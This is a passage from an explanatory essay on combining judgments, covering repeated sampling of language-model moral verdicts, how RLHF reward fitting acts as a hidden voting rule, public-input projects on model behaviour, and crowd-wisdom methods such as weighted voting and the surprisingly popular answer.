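The second term is sampling noise, and E denotes an average over wordings. More samples per wording shrink only that term, while more wordings shrink both. In the example, σ² is 0.21 and there is no sampling noise. Ten samples of each of five wordings give a standard error of about 20 percentage points, the same as one sample of each would. Fifty wordings reduce it to 6.5 points.

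Some biases cancel when the wordings come in balanced pairs. A model biased towards answering "no" will seem to oppose an action when asked whether it approves, and to support it when asked whether it opposes. Averaging the answers to both questions, each asked with the options in both orders, largely removes the effects of word and position. Huang also collected free-text decisions from the models and had another model classify them. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 both with the models' ratings of the two options and with the balanced averages. So models can have fairly stable moral leanings that a single yes-or-no question misrepresents.

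Sampling many wordings doesn't remove a leaning that appears under all of them. If a model's training has led it to give animal suffering too little or too much weight, its answers to all fifty wordings will reflect that mistake. The result also depends on which wordings the developer considers reasonable. Stories told from the farmer's point of view might give a different majority from stories told from a campaigner's, and there is no neutral list to sample from. The votes also can't establish which side is right. In the example, the model's average competence across wordings is 0.7 if eating this meat is wrong and 0.3 if it is permissible, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as a poll of people.

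Varying the prompt doesn't always help on factual problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, had an open model attempt 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. With a single prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of four prompts, it solved 38, 40 and 40, well within the range of the single-prompt runs. The alternative prompts tended to do worse on their own, which may have offset any benefit from variety.

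Nitarach's main explanation is that the samples' errors were already uncorrelated, so the new prompts had no correlation to reduce. But the formula behind this claim estimates the correlation separately for each problem, from the same answers it uses to estimate accuracy. With *N* samples, it always gives −1/(*N*−1), unless the samples are all right or all wrong. For eight samples that is −1/7, whether one is right or seven are. The formula therefore can't detect a shared bias, which is visible only when different problems are compared.

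Developers can also train a model to be more consistent without improving its judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Google model write competing arguments about moral dilemmas, judge which were best, and learn from its own judgments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the trained model was slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables, accepted questionable assumptions in users' questions more often, and sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. Someone who used stability as a test of moral judgment would have thought the trained model better.

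### What repeated samples are good for

Repeated sampling is still a good, easy way to detect instability. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, stories that got different verdicts in identical runs were also more likely to get a different verdict after a rewrite, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model. Disagreement between samples is therefore a warning that a verdict is fragile. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is stable, so a developer who cares about a verdict should also test it by reversing the options, asking the opposite question and changing the narrator.

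Sampling can also show where a model has no fixed view. In that study, verdicts that blamed everyone or nobody changed far more often than verdicts that blamed one side. If a model's answers to a question about euthanasia split almost evenly when the question is reworded, reporting the split is more honest than reporting only the slightly more common answer. A developer could also have the model lay out both positions or refer the decision to a person.

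On factual questions, a developer can stop sampling once the samples agree. In Ding's simulation, this rule used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. It saves computing time because the remaining samples would rarely change the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Finally, repeated samples can supply different arguments. Ku trained a model to score the reasoning in five samples from a small model, and the scorer sometimes picked a correct answer that only one or two samples had given. On nine questions where the scorer was right and the majority was wrong, the reasoning in those rare samples covered the options more carefully. Someone who reads the samples can use such reasoning, which a vote discards.

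Changing only the random seed may produce little variety, though. On open-ended problems, Althoubi found that a model gave only 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning as it did without. A more direct way to get variety is to ask for different points of view. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their model argue each dilemma from five ethical positions, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and care ethics, which emphasises relationships and responsibility for others. Someone thinking about factory farming could do the same to look for considerations they had missed. They would have no reason to count the arguments on each side, because the instructions determine those numbers.

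## Combining human preferences in AI training

Developers usually train language models on pooled human preferences, so a model's moral verdicts partly reflect an earlier vote among people. This vote is easy to overlook because it takes place inside a statistical calculation. The best-known training method of this kind is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which companies use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

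### From comparisons to a trained model

The people who compare the answers are called annotators. The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*), and developers usually fit it with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers *y* to another answer *y*′ with probability

$$P(y \succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. The developer fits the model by searching for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

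Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of this step, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times *e*^(β*r*(*y*)), where β controls how strongly the training favours high scores.

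Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, and the original model gives the two equally often. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 1, the trained model gives the more popular answer 70% of the time. If β is 5, it does so nearly 99% of the time, so users rarely see the answer that 30% of annotators preferred.

Fitting a single set of scores to the choices of people who disagree combines their votes, so the calculation acts as a voting rule even though nobody picks one. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects also combine votes before fitting, by showing the same pair of answers to several annotators and keeping only the majority's choice.

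### Estimating a truth or finding a compromise

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, describes two views of what a vote is for. On the "rationalist" view, which Condorcet held, voters disagree because some misjudge the options, and the aim is to find the ranking most likely to be correct. On the "relativist" view, voters disagree because they have different values, and the aim is a fair compromise.

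Young illustrates the rationalist view with an example of Condorcet's, in which 60 voters compare three options. Young supposes that these are ways of reducing crime. Hiring police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. The majorities form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. But if each voter compares any two options correctly with the same probability *p*, above one half, and all these judgments are independent, one can calculate how probable the votes would be if a given ranking were correct. This is proportional to

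$$p^{s}(1-p)^{180-s}$$

where *s* is the number of the 180 pairwise votes that agree with the ranking. The ranking "sentences, training, police" agrees with 104 votes, more than any other, so it is the most likely to be correct. If *p* is 0.6, the votes are about five times as probable under this ranking as under the runner-up, which agrees with 100.

The ranking that matches the most votes also contradicts the fewest, which makes it a natural compromise. A relativist could therefore choose the same ranking as Condorcet without believing that any ranking is correct.

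Bradley–Terry fitting can also be interpreted in two ways. If each answer has one true quality and annotators perceive it with some random error, the fitted scores estimate that quality. Unlike in Condorcet's model, annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. If annotators have different values, the same scores are a compromise between them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, think the second interpretation suits AI alignment better, because people can legitimately disagree about how a model should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a similar point about treating annotators as noisy sensors of an objective truth.

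Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B. The comparison may be hard, so that each of them had a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. If each person makes the comparison once, nobody can tell these cases apart. Asking everyone again would help, since people would repeat their choice only 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second, but it wouldn't show whether those firm opinions are correct.

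Random errors may not cancel out either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators who answered less consistently tended to rate content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. A project with more of these annotators would therefore get lower harm ratings on average.

Showing that a voting rule is the best estimate of the truth under some model of voters' errors does not prove much. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) showed that every rule has this property unless votes are required to be independent given the correct outcome, in which case only some common rules have it. So anyone who defends a rule as a way of finding the truth also has to defend their assumptions about how voters go wrong.

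### Training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others in pairwise comparisons, summed over all voters. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score independently of the others.

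The best-fitting scores rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates. If an answer wins more often than the scores predict, raising its score improves the fit, so at the best fit each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each answer beats the others this often:

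| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the other two answers. The scores imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. No scores could match all three comparisons. A beats B and C equally often, so B and C would need equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. If the original model gives the three answers equally often and β is 5, the trained model gives B about 82% of the time.

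The winner changes if the developer first replaces each set of votes with the majority's choice. A then wins both of its contests and gets the highest score. This seemingly routine data cleaning has changed the voting rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the formula developers minimise in training can also change the voting rule.

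Which answer should win depends on what the vote is for. B is the better compromise in that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of Borda, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over polarising ones, and which critics say rewards blandness. B is harder to defend as an estimate of the truth. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the best option more reliably than majority comparisons do. But for 100 voters split in this way, under Condorcet's assumptions, B is the most likely to be best only if each judgment has less than about a 50.5% chance of being right, and A is more likely above that threshold.

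Condorcet objected that Borda's rule lets irrelevant options affect the result. In the example, A would beat B 60 to 40 without C. If the developer instead adds two paraphrases of C, B's average win rate rises to 0.85 and A's stays at 0.6. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the outcome depends partly on which answers the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

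Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than 20% of all annotators truly prefer A to B and B to C, but claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below 0.6 and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies methods that remove this incentive. Its main example is to follow the preferences of one person picked at random, but the result is only as likely to be correct as one person's judgment.

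### How fitting can overrule everyone

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a Borda count will rank the preferred answer higher. But a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so developers make it calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that this can lead the model to give the lower score to the answer that everyone prefers.

In their model, the reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and each voter ranks answers in the same way but with their own weights. They consider two requirements. *Pareto optimality* means that an answer scores higher than another if every voter prefers it. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that the scores agree with the majority on every pair, provided that some choice of weights could achieve this. They show that Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide range of similar methods can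 violate both requirements, even if the developer knows every voter's complete ranking.

Here is a version of their example. Three answers have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A 60% majority ranks them in that order, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The best-fitting model spaces the three scores evenly, which requires putting all the weight on the first feature. Now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of the third answer loses a little of the first feature and gains half that amount of the second. The minority dislikes the first feature, so it prefers the copy. The majority cares three times as much about the second feature as about the first, so it also prefers the copy. But the copies barely change the fit, so the model scores the third answer's copy below the original. The unanimous preference has little influence because the two answers are so similar.

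Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It follows the Copeland ranking as closely as a weighted sum allows, but never overrules a unanimous preference. They present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that Pareto optimality can still fail if the scores come from polynomials of any fixed degree or from certain small neural networks. They restored it for weighted sums under the idealised condition that compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that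 violates both requirements less often than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

These theorems show that a fitted model can contradict a unanimous preference. They don't establish how often this happens in practice. Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" can also be a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The model could then give a higher reward to the answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

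### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose each person in the example with A, B and C gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. The majority might get 1 from A and 0.9 from B, while the minority gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The average benefit is then 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. But with the same rankings, the majority might instead get 0.1 from B and the minority 0.9 from A, which would make the averages 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B.

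Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by average benefit if individual variation follows the same pattern for every answer, but that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

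Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average benefit. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any model could provide to the average benefit that the trained model provides. They assume that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model, in which someone who gets *d* more benefit from one answer than from another prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−κ*d*)), where κ measures how sensitive people's choices are to differences in benefit.

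For example, let κ be 10. Suppose that 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 80% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B, but A wins only about 42% of comparisons. The 20% who prefer A choose it almost every time, but each of their comparisons counts as only one vote.

Gölz and colleagues show that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about κ/2. When κ is 10, for some populations no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the achievable benefit. Standard training does worse, with a distortion of at least about κ when κ is large. Its distortion can grow exponentially with κ when developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original.

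An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee, about κ/2, in both settings. It trains a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival model. In the example with A, B and C, the model would always give A. If the majorities form a cycle, it chooses among answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the majorities.

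Low distortion means that a model serves people well on average, whatever they want. Its moral answers could still be wrong, unless what is right is whatever benefits these people most.

### Voters who judge what is good for themselves

Many of these comparisons are about the annotators' own needs, such as which explanation they find more useful. There is a jury theorem for such votes. Each voter has a separate correct answer, namely the option that is better for that voter. Suppose option A is better for a share *m* of voters, and each voter independently recognises the better option with probability *p*. The expected share of votes for A is

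$$mp+(1-m)(1-p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2m-1)(2p-1)$$

If *p* is above one half, this share exceeds one half exactly when *m* does. A large group will therefore almost certainly choose the option that is better for most of its members, which is what "correct" means here.

Finding the option that is better for most people takes more voters than finding a single shared truth. If A is better for 60% of people, and each voter has a 60% chance of correctly judging which option is better for them, only 52% are expected to vote for A. A majority vote of about 1,000 people then picks A about 90% of the time, whereas 101 voters with the same 60% accuracy would find a shared truth 98% of the time.

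The theorem has the same weakness as the original if people misjudge their interests in the same direction. For example, many might enjoy flattering answers that mislead them. The correct answer also depends on who votes, so the option that is better for most annotators may not be better for most users, as with the Pell Grant. And what is better for most voters is a poor standard for many moral questions, since cheap meat could be good for most voters even if producing it is wrong.

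### Majority labels for moral questions

Researchers have also used people's verdicts to teach models about morality directly. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled moral scenarios for the ETHICS dataset, released in 2020, and the researchers discarded those on which labellers disagreed too much. Scruples, released the same year, collected about 625,000 of Reddit users' judgments on 32,000 real-life stories. The Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi, a model it released in 2021, on 1.7 million judgments from these and other datasets. Anyone could type a moral question into Delphi's website and get a verdict. Critics objected that the site presented crowdworkers' opinions as moral advice, and Delphi's developers stressed that it only described people's judgments.

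ETHICS discarded disputed scenarios, which made the remaining labels more reliable but removed the contested questions. A model that scores well on the remaining scenarios has learned what nearly everyone agrees on. Scruples kept the number of votes on each side, so researchers could train models to predict how divided people would be. Researchers can check those predictions against actual votes, but the votes measure opinion rather than which answer is true.

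A single majority label hides how divided people are, since votes of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 produce the same label. When the group of annotators is small, the label can also contradict the majority view in the population. If 60% of a population considers an act wrong, a majority of three randomly chosen people will call it acceptable about 35% of the time.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined majority-vote labels in one dataset of online posts, focusing on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive ones. Its results, which cover only one family of models, suggest that these labels make models overconfident on the posts that people dispute. Each post had three annotators, so a two-to-one vote could mean that they had different standards for what counts as hateful, or that one of them misread the post. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises another possibility, that annotators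 choose different answers because several are acceptable, in which case the losing answer may not be a mistake.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a list of principles, called a *constitution*, and trained a model to follow it.

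The organisers used software to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and favoured proposals with support in every group rather than simply those with the most votes. One way to do this is to multiply together the shares of each group that support a proposal. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and another contains 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a proposal, it has 82% support overall, but its product is only 0.29. A proposal supported by 75% of each group has less support overall but a higher product, 0.56, so it ranks first.

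In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge answers to contested prompts. It compared their views with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two conflicted. OpenAI decided which changes to make, so the participants had only an advisory role.

Both companies aimed to give the public some influence over how models behave, and neither claimed to have discovered moral truths in this way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles people can play in such projects. As an *extension* of the developers, they apply the developers' views to new cases, and the developers can overrule them. As *evidence*, their judgments give developers reason to believe something about the question itself or about public opinion. As an *authority*, they have the right to decide what the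 model should do, whether or not their decision is correct.

The role people are given affects how to choose them and combine their answers. To find out whether a medical answer is accurate, a developer should ask doctors, and a majority vote may be reasonable on Condorcet's grounds. To find out what the public considers offensive, the developer needs a representative sample and should report percentages. Coyne argues that a group with authority must also be a representative sample, and that developers must agree to be bound by its decisions. High agreement among annotators is a good sign if they are judging a fact, but a group that represents a divided public should not be expected to agree highly.

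OpenAI's survey mostly treated people's answers as evidence of public opinion. Anthropic's experiment came closer to giving participants authority, because their votes determined the principles for one experimental model, but the company still designed the process and decided what to do with the result.

### Fair decisions without a known truth

A company that releases a chatbot has to decide how it will respond to questions about abortion or eating meat, even if nobody can establish the right answer. A vote can be a fair way to decide. It gives each participant an equal say, and the losers can accept the result without admitting that they were wrong. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way of settling disagreements, and that people have more reason to accept it when they vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another.

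Tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally, but it would ignore how many people support each option. The more realistic alternative is for a few employees to decide. They may know more about AI than the public, but it is hard to see why their moral views should settle how a system with millions of users behaves.

People can vote on how a chatbot should handle a moral question instead of voting on the question itself. For example, people who disagree about factory farming could agree that a chatbot should present the main arguments on both sides. Their decision about the chatbot can be fair whichever side is right about factory farming.

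However, equal treatment doesn't determine the voting rule. Borda's rule and the Copeland rule both count everyone equally, yet from the same rankings B wins under Borda's rule and A wins under the Copeland rule. Someone has to choose between them and defend the choice, which can't happen if the rule is hidden in a training formula. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers combine several people's rankings by an explicit rule, in a separate step before they fit the reward model. It also suggests selecting participants the way organisers select citizens' assemblies, and appointing representatives for those who can't take part, such as small children and animals.

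Coyne recommends that developers split the annotators' task into parts and use a different process for each. As with premise voting, experts could check the facts, while a representative group decides how the chatbot should handle moral disagreement.

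## Methods that do more than count votes

A simple majority vote gives every verdict the same weight and ignores whatever else the voters know. Researchers have proposed giving some voters more weight, choosing the voters differently, and using people's predictions or reasons as well as their verdicts. Most of these methods work well on factual questions, where researchers can check the results. On contested moral questions, each depends on an assumption that is hard to test.

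### Weighting votes by reliability

If some voters are more reliable than others, they should have more influence. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much more. For a yes-or-no question and independent voters, the best weight for a voter with competence *p*ᵢ is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If both answers are equally probable beforehand, the group should choose the one with the larger total weight. As in List's formula, each vote multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by *p*ᵢ/(1−*p*ᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weights can be summed.

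A voter with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and a voter with 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so the better voter outweighs five of the weaker ones but not six. When two voters with a competence of 0.6 join one with 0.9, weighted voting always picks the better voter's answer and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and a voter with a competence of 0.3 has a weight of −0.85, so their support counts against an answer.

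These weights require an estimate of each voter's competence, which usually comes from a record of past answers. No such record exists for contested moral questions, so nobody can tell whether a voter's weight should be positive or negative.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which Kohli tested, needs no answer key. In simplified form, it takes the majority's answers as provisionally correct and measures how often each voter agrees with them. It converts these rates into weights, recalculates the answers with them, and repeats until the results stop changing. The full method uses probabilities instead of firm answers. Yuan and colleagues' method for moral dilemmas works similarly, with scores in place of votes.

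Dawid and Skene's method assumes that voters' errors are independent given the correct answer. Suppose seven models answer many yes-or-no questions. Three always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. The other four are each right 70% of the time, independently of all the other models.

The three similar models lose a majority vote only when all four others oppose them, which happens on about 10% of questions. They therefore agree with the majority 90% of the time, while each of the other four does so only 64% of the time. These rates give each of the three a weight of 2.19 and each of the four a weight of 0.58. Together, the three now outweigh the four by 6.6 to 2.3, so they win every vote. Further rounds raise their estimated reliability to 100% and lower that of the four better models to 54%.

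| Way of combining the seven models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 69% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 60% |
| Best weights, counting the three similar models as one voter | 81% |

The method makes the panel less accurate because it treats similarity as a sign of reliability. Even where an answer key exists, weighting has limited benefit when most voters share errors. Kohli found that better weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between nine actual models and nine independent ones.

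### Choosing voters who add something new

Someone who knows which models resemble one another can choose a more varied panel. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes may be more useful.

Their method starts with the most accurate model. At each step, it adds the model *j* that has the largest value of

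$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S)$$

where *Y* is the correct answer, *X*ⱼ is the model's answer and *X*_S is the set of answers from models already on the panel. This quantity, called *conditional mutual information*, measures how much the new model's answer would reduce the uncertainty that remains about the correct one. An exact copy of a panel member scores zero, however accurate it is.

In a test with twelve models and yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions, the five models this method chose were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. Four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI, and their errors were closely correlated. This method chose only two of those four and added models from three other companies. On a test of general knowledge, panels of six chosen by this method were wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for panels of the most accurate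 models. The gains were smaller for classifying film reviews, where the models' errors were even more closely correlated.

Turkmen and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that rewards accuracy and penalises agreement with the models already chosen. In the medical test, it soon added two models that were right only about 66% of the time. Accurate models agree with each other partly because they are right, so penalising agreement can exclude good models.

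This is a serious problem on moral questions, where people can measure only agreement. Turkmen and colleagues used the correct answers to four fifths of their questions to estimate how much each model would add. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether a model that disagrees with the rest has a valuable independent view or is answering at random. Developers can still look for models with different training data and methods, and pollsters can recruit people with different experience of farming. These are reasonable ways to reduce shared error, but nobody can confirm from the votes that they have worked.

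### Letting unsure voters abstain

A group can also be improved by letting its less reliable members abstain. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proved a jury theorem for voters who first learn how reliable they are. Each voter answers a series of practice questions and is told after each one whether the answer was right. The voter then calculates the probability that their competence is above one half, and joins the final vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold.

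For example, a voter who starts with no idea how competent they are and gets three of five practice questions right should be about 66% sure that their competence is above one half. They vote if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 75%.

Karge simulated groups in which half the voters had a 75% chance of answering a question correctly and half had a 35% chance. Each voter first answers 19 practice questions and, at a threshold of 50%, votes only if they get at least ten right. Nearly all the better voters pass, compared with about 9% of the worse ones. For a group of 50, this raises the probability of a correct majority from about 73% to about 99%, counting ties as failures. Very high thresholds make the group less accurate because too many good voters abstain.

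The theorem also shows that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. This requires average competence to stay above one half by some fixed amount, and every competent voter to have some minimum chance of taking part. It also assumes that voters' errors are independent. Karge suggests using the method to reduce false answers from groups of language models, but tested it only in simulations.

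On contested moral questions, nobody can tell voters whether their practice answers were right. Voters could instead practise on settled questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, but Karge's theorem assumes that the practice questions are of the same kind as the final one.

Without feedback, voters would have to decide whether to abstain based on how confident they feel. People who feel sure about eating meat may have thought about it carefully or may be strongly attached to one side. If 60 of 100 people are mildly inclined to think it wrong, 40 are certain that it is permissible, and everyone who is unsure abstains, a 60% majority becomes a unanimous vote for the other side. That would improve the result only if people who are certain were more likely to be right.

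### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people for their own answer and to predict what percentage of others will agree with them. The group then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer, even if only a minority voted for it.

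They illustrate the idea by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the correct answer, "yes", is both the popular answer and the surprisingly popular one.

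An idealised version of the two questions shows why votes and confidence aren't enough:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who would say yes if "yes" were correct | 95% | 67% |
| People who would say yes if "no" were correct | 67% | 17% |
| People who do say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
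| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers differ. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence levels must give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong. The predictions make it possible to tell the two cases apart.

Prelec and colleagues proved that in a large group of ideal voters, people always underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everyone votes for it. Those who vote for an answer think it more probable than those who vote against it do. If they all reason correctly from their evidence, this means that the answer would get more votes if it were true than if it were false. No voter is certain whether it is true, so each predicts a vote share between the shares it would get in the two cases. The correct answer gets the higher share, which exceeds the average prediction.

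The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same background knowledge, knows how people would vote if each answer were true, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's theorem. It also assumes that people disagree only because each has some private evidence, which is independent of other people's evidence once the correct answer is fixed. Prelec and colleagues show that the rule still works under some departures from these assumptions, such as when people predict the vote by assuming that their own answer is correct.

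They tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The art prices show how the rule can correct a shared bias. Art professionals knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tended to guess low. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Under the new rule, about 25% of the votes were enough to classify a work as expensive, because people had predicted even fewer such votes.

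### Whether the rule works for moral views

Prelec and colleagues recommend their rule for questions whose answers nobody can verify, including some in law, history and public policy. Moral questions seem at first to be suitable too. People who have worked on factory farms may resemble the people who know about Harrisburg. They know what everyone else knows, have some further evidence, and may expect most people to disagree with them.

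But the rule works only if people's votes depend on the truth and their predictions reflect that dependence. If people's views about eating meat come mainly from habit and culture, the same number would call it wrong whether or not it is. The difference between the predicted and actual votes would then measure only how well people know one another's opinions.

In the poll of 1,000 people, 70% said that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. The rule would choose "permissible" if respondents had predicted, on average, that 80% would say this, and "wrong" if they had predicted 60%. News coverage of animal activists could easily shift the average prediction by that much. So could people's reluctance to state an unpopular view in public, since others would then underestimate how common it is.

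The rule can also favour fringe beliefs. Suppose that 5% of people hold a strange moral view and expect 10% to share it, while everyone else expects 1% to hold it. The average prediction is 1.45%, so the strange view is surprisingly popular. In Prelec and colleagues' model, this result would be good evidence for the view, because the minority's extra information would explain it. In practice, people with unusual views may expect more agreement because they know more people like themselves.

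Even if all the assumptions hold, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the available evidence, and Prelec and colleagues note that this answer can be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. For example, a whole society could lack evidence about what animals experience, and predicting other people's votes would not supply it.

### Philosophers' predictions about one another

The 2009 survey of philosophers is a rare chance to apply the rule to philosophical questions, because some participants also predicted the results. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 727 people predicted the answers of philosophers at 99 leading departments, and that 216 of the 727 were from those departments themselves. The average prediction was off by 20 percentage points or more on many of the thirty questions.

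*Majoritarian Philosophy*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposed using these results to estimate which philosophical views are true. It replied to an Econlib (2009) post about the survey, apparently in December 2009. It names four indicators: the most popular answer among all participants, the most popular among professors at the leading departments, the most popular among those professors who specialise in the topic, and the surprisingly popular answer among the professors.

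The blogger informally compared their own opinions with the professors' most popular answers and could comfortably accept 25 of the 30. They were most tempted to disagree on moral realism and on whether aesthetic value is objective. All four indicators favoured moral realism, and the blogger, who was inclined to reject it, considered changing their mind. The indicators conflicted on aesthetic value. The full group and the specialists called it subjective, while the professors called it objective, which was also the surprisingly popular answer. The post doesn't test which indicator is more reliable, and there is no answer key to base such a test on.

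Bourget and Chalmers's summary suggests that the rule would rarely change the result of an ordinary vote. On about 23 of the thirty questions, the leading view seems to have done better than predicted, so the rule would agree with the vote. For example, the professors expected an even split on whether there is a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but 71% of those who took a side said there is. The rule would overturn the vote on only two questions, choosing rationalism over empiricism and rejecting physicalism about the mind. On the remaining five, predictions were within about one percentage point of the result.

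The professors also expected consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, to be the most popular ethical theory, but deontology was. On Prelec and colleagues' assumptions, this would be evidence for deontology. But the professors may have overestimated consequentialism because its supporters are prominent or publish a lot. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What do philosophers believe?*, conclude that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views are in their profession. The surprisingly popular rule depends on voters understanding how their colleagues form opinions, and these philosophers may not.

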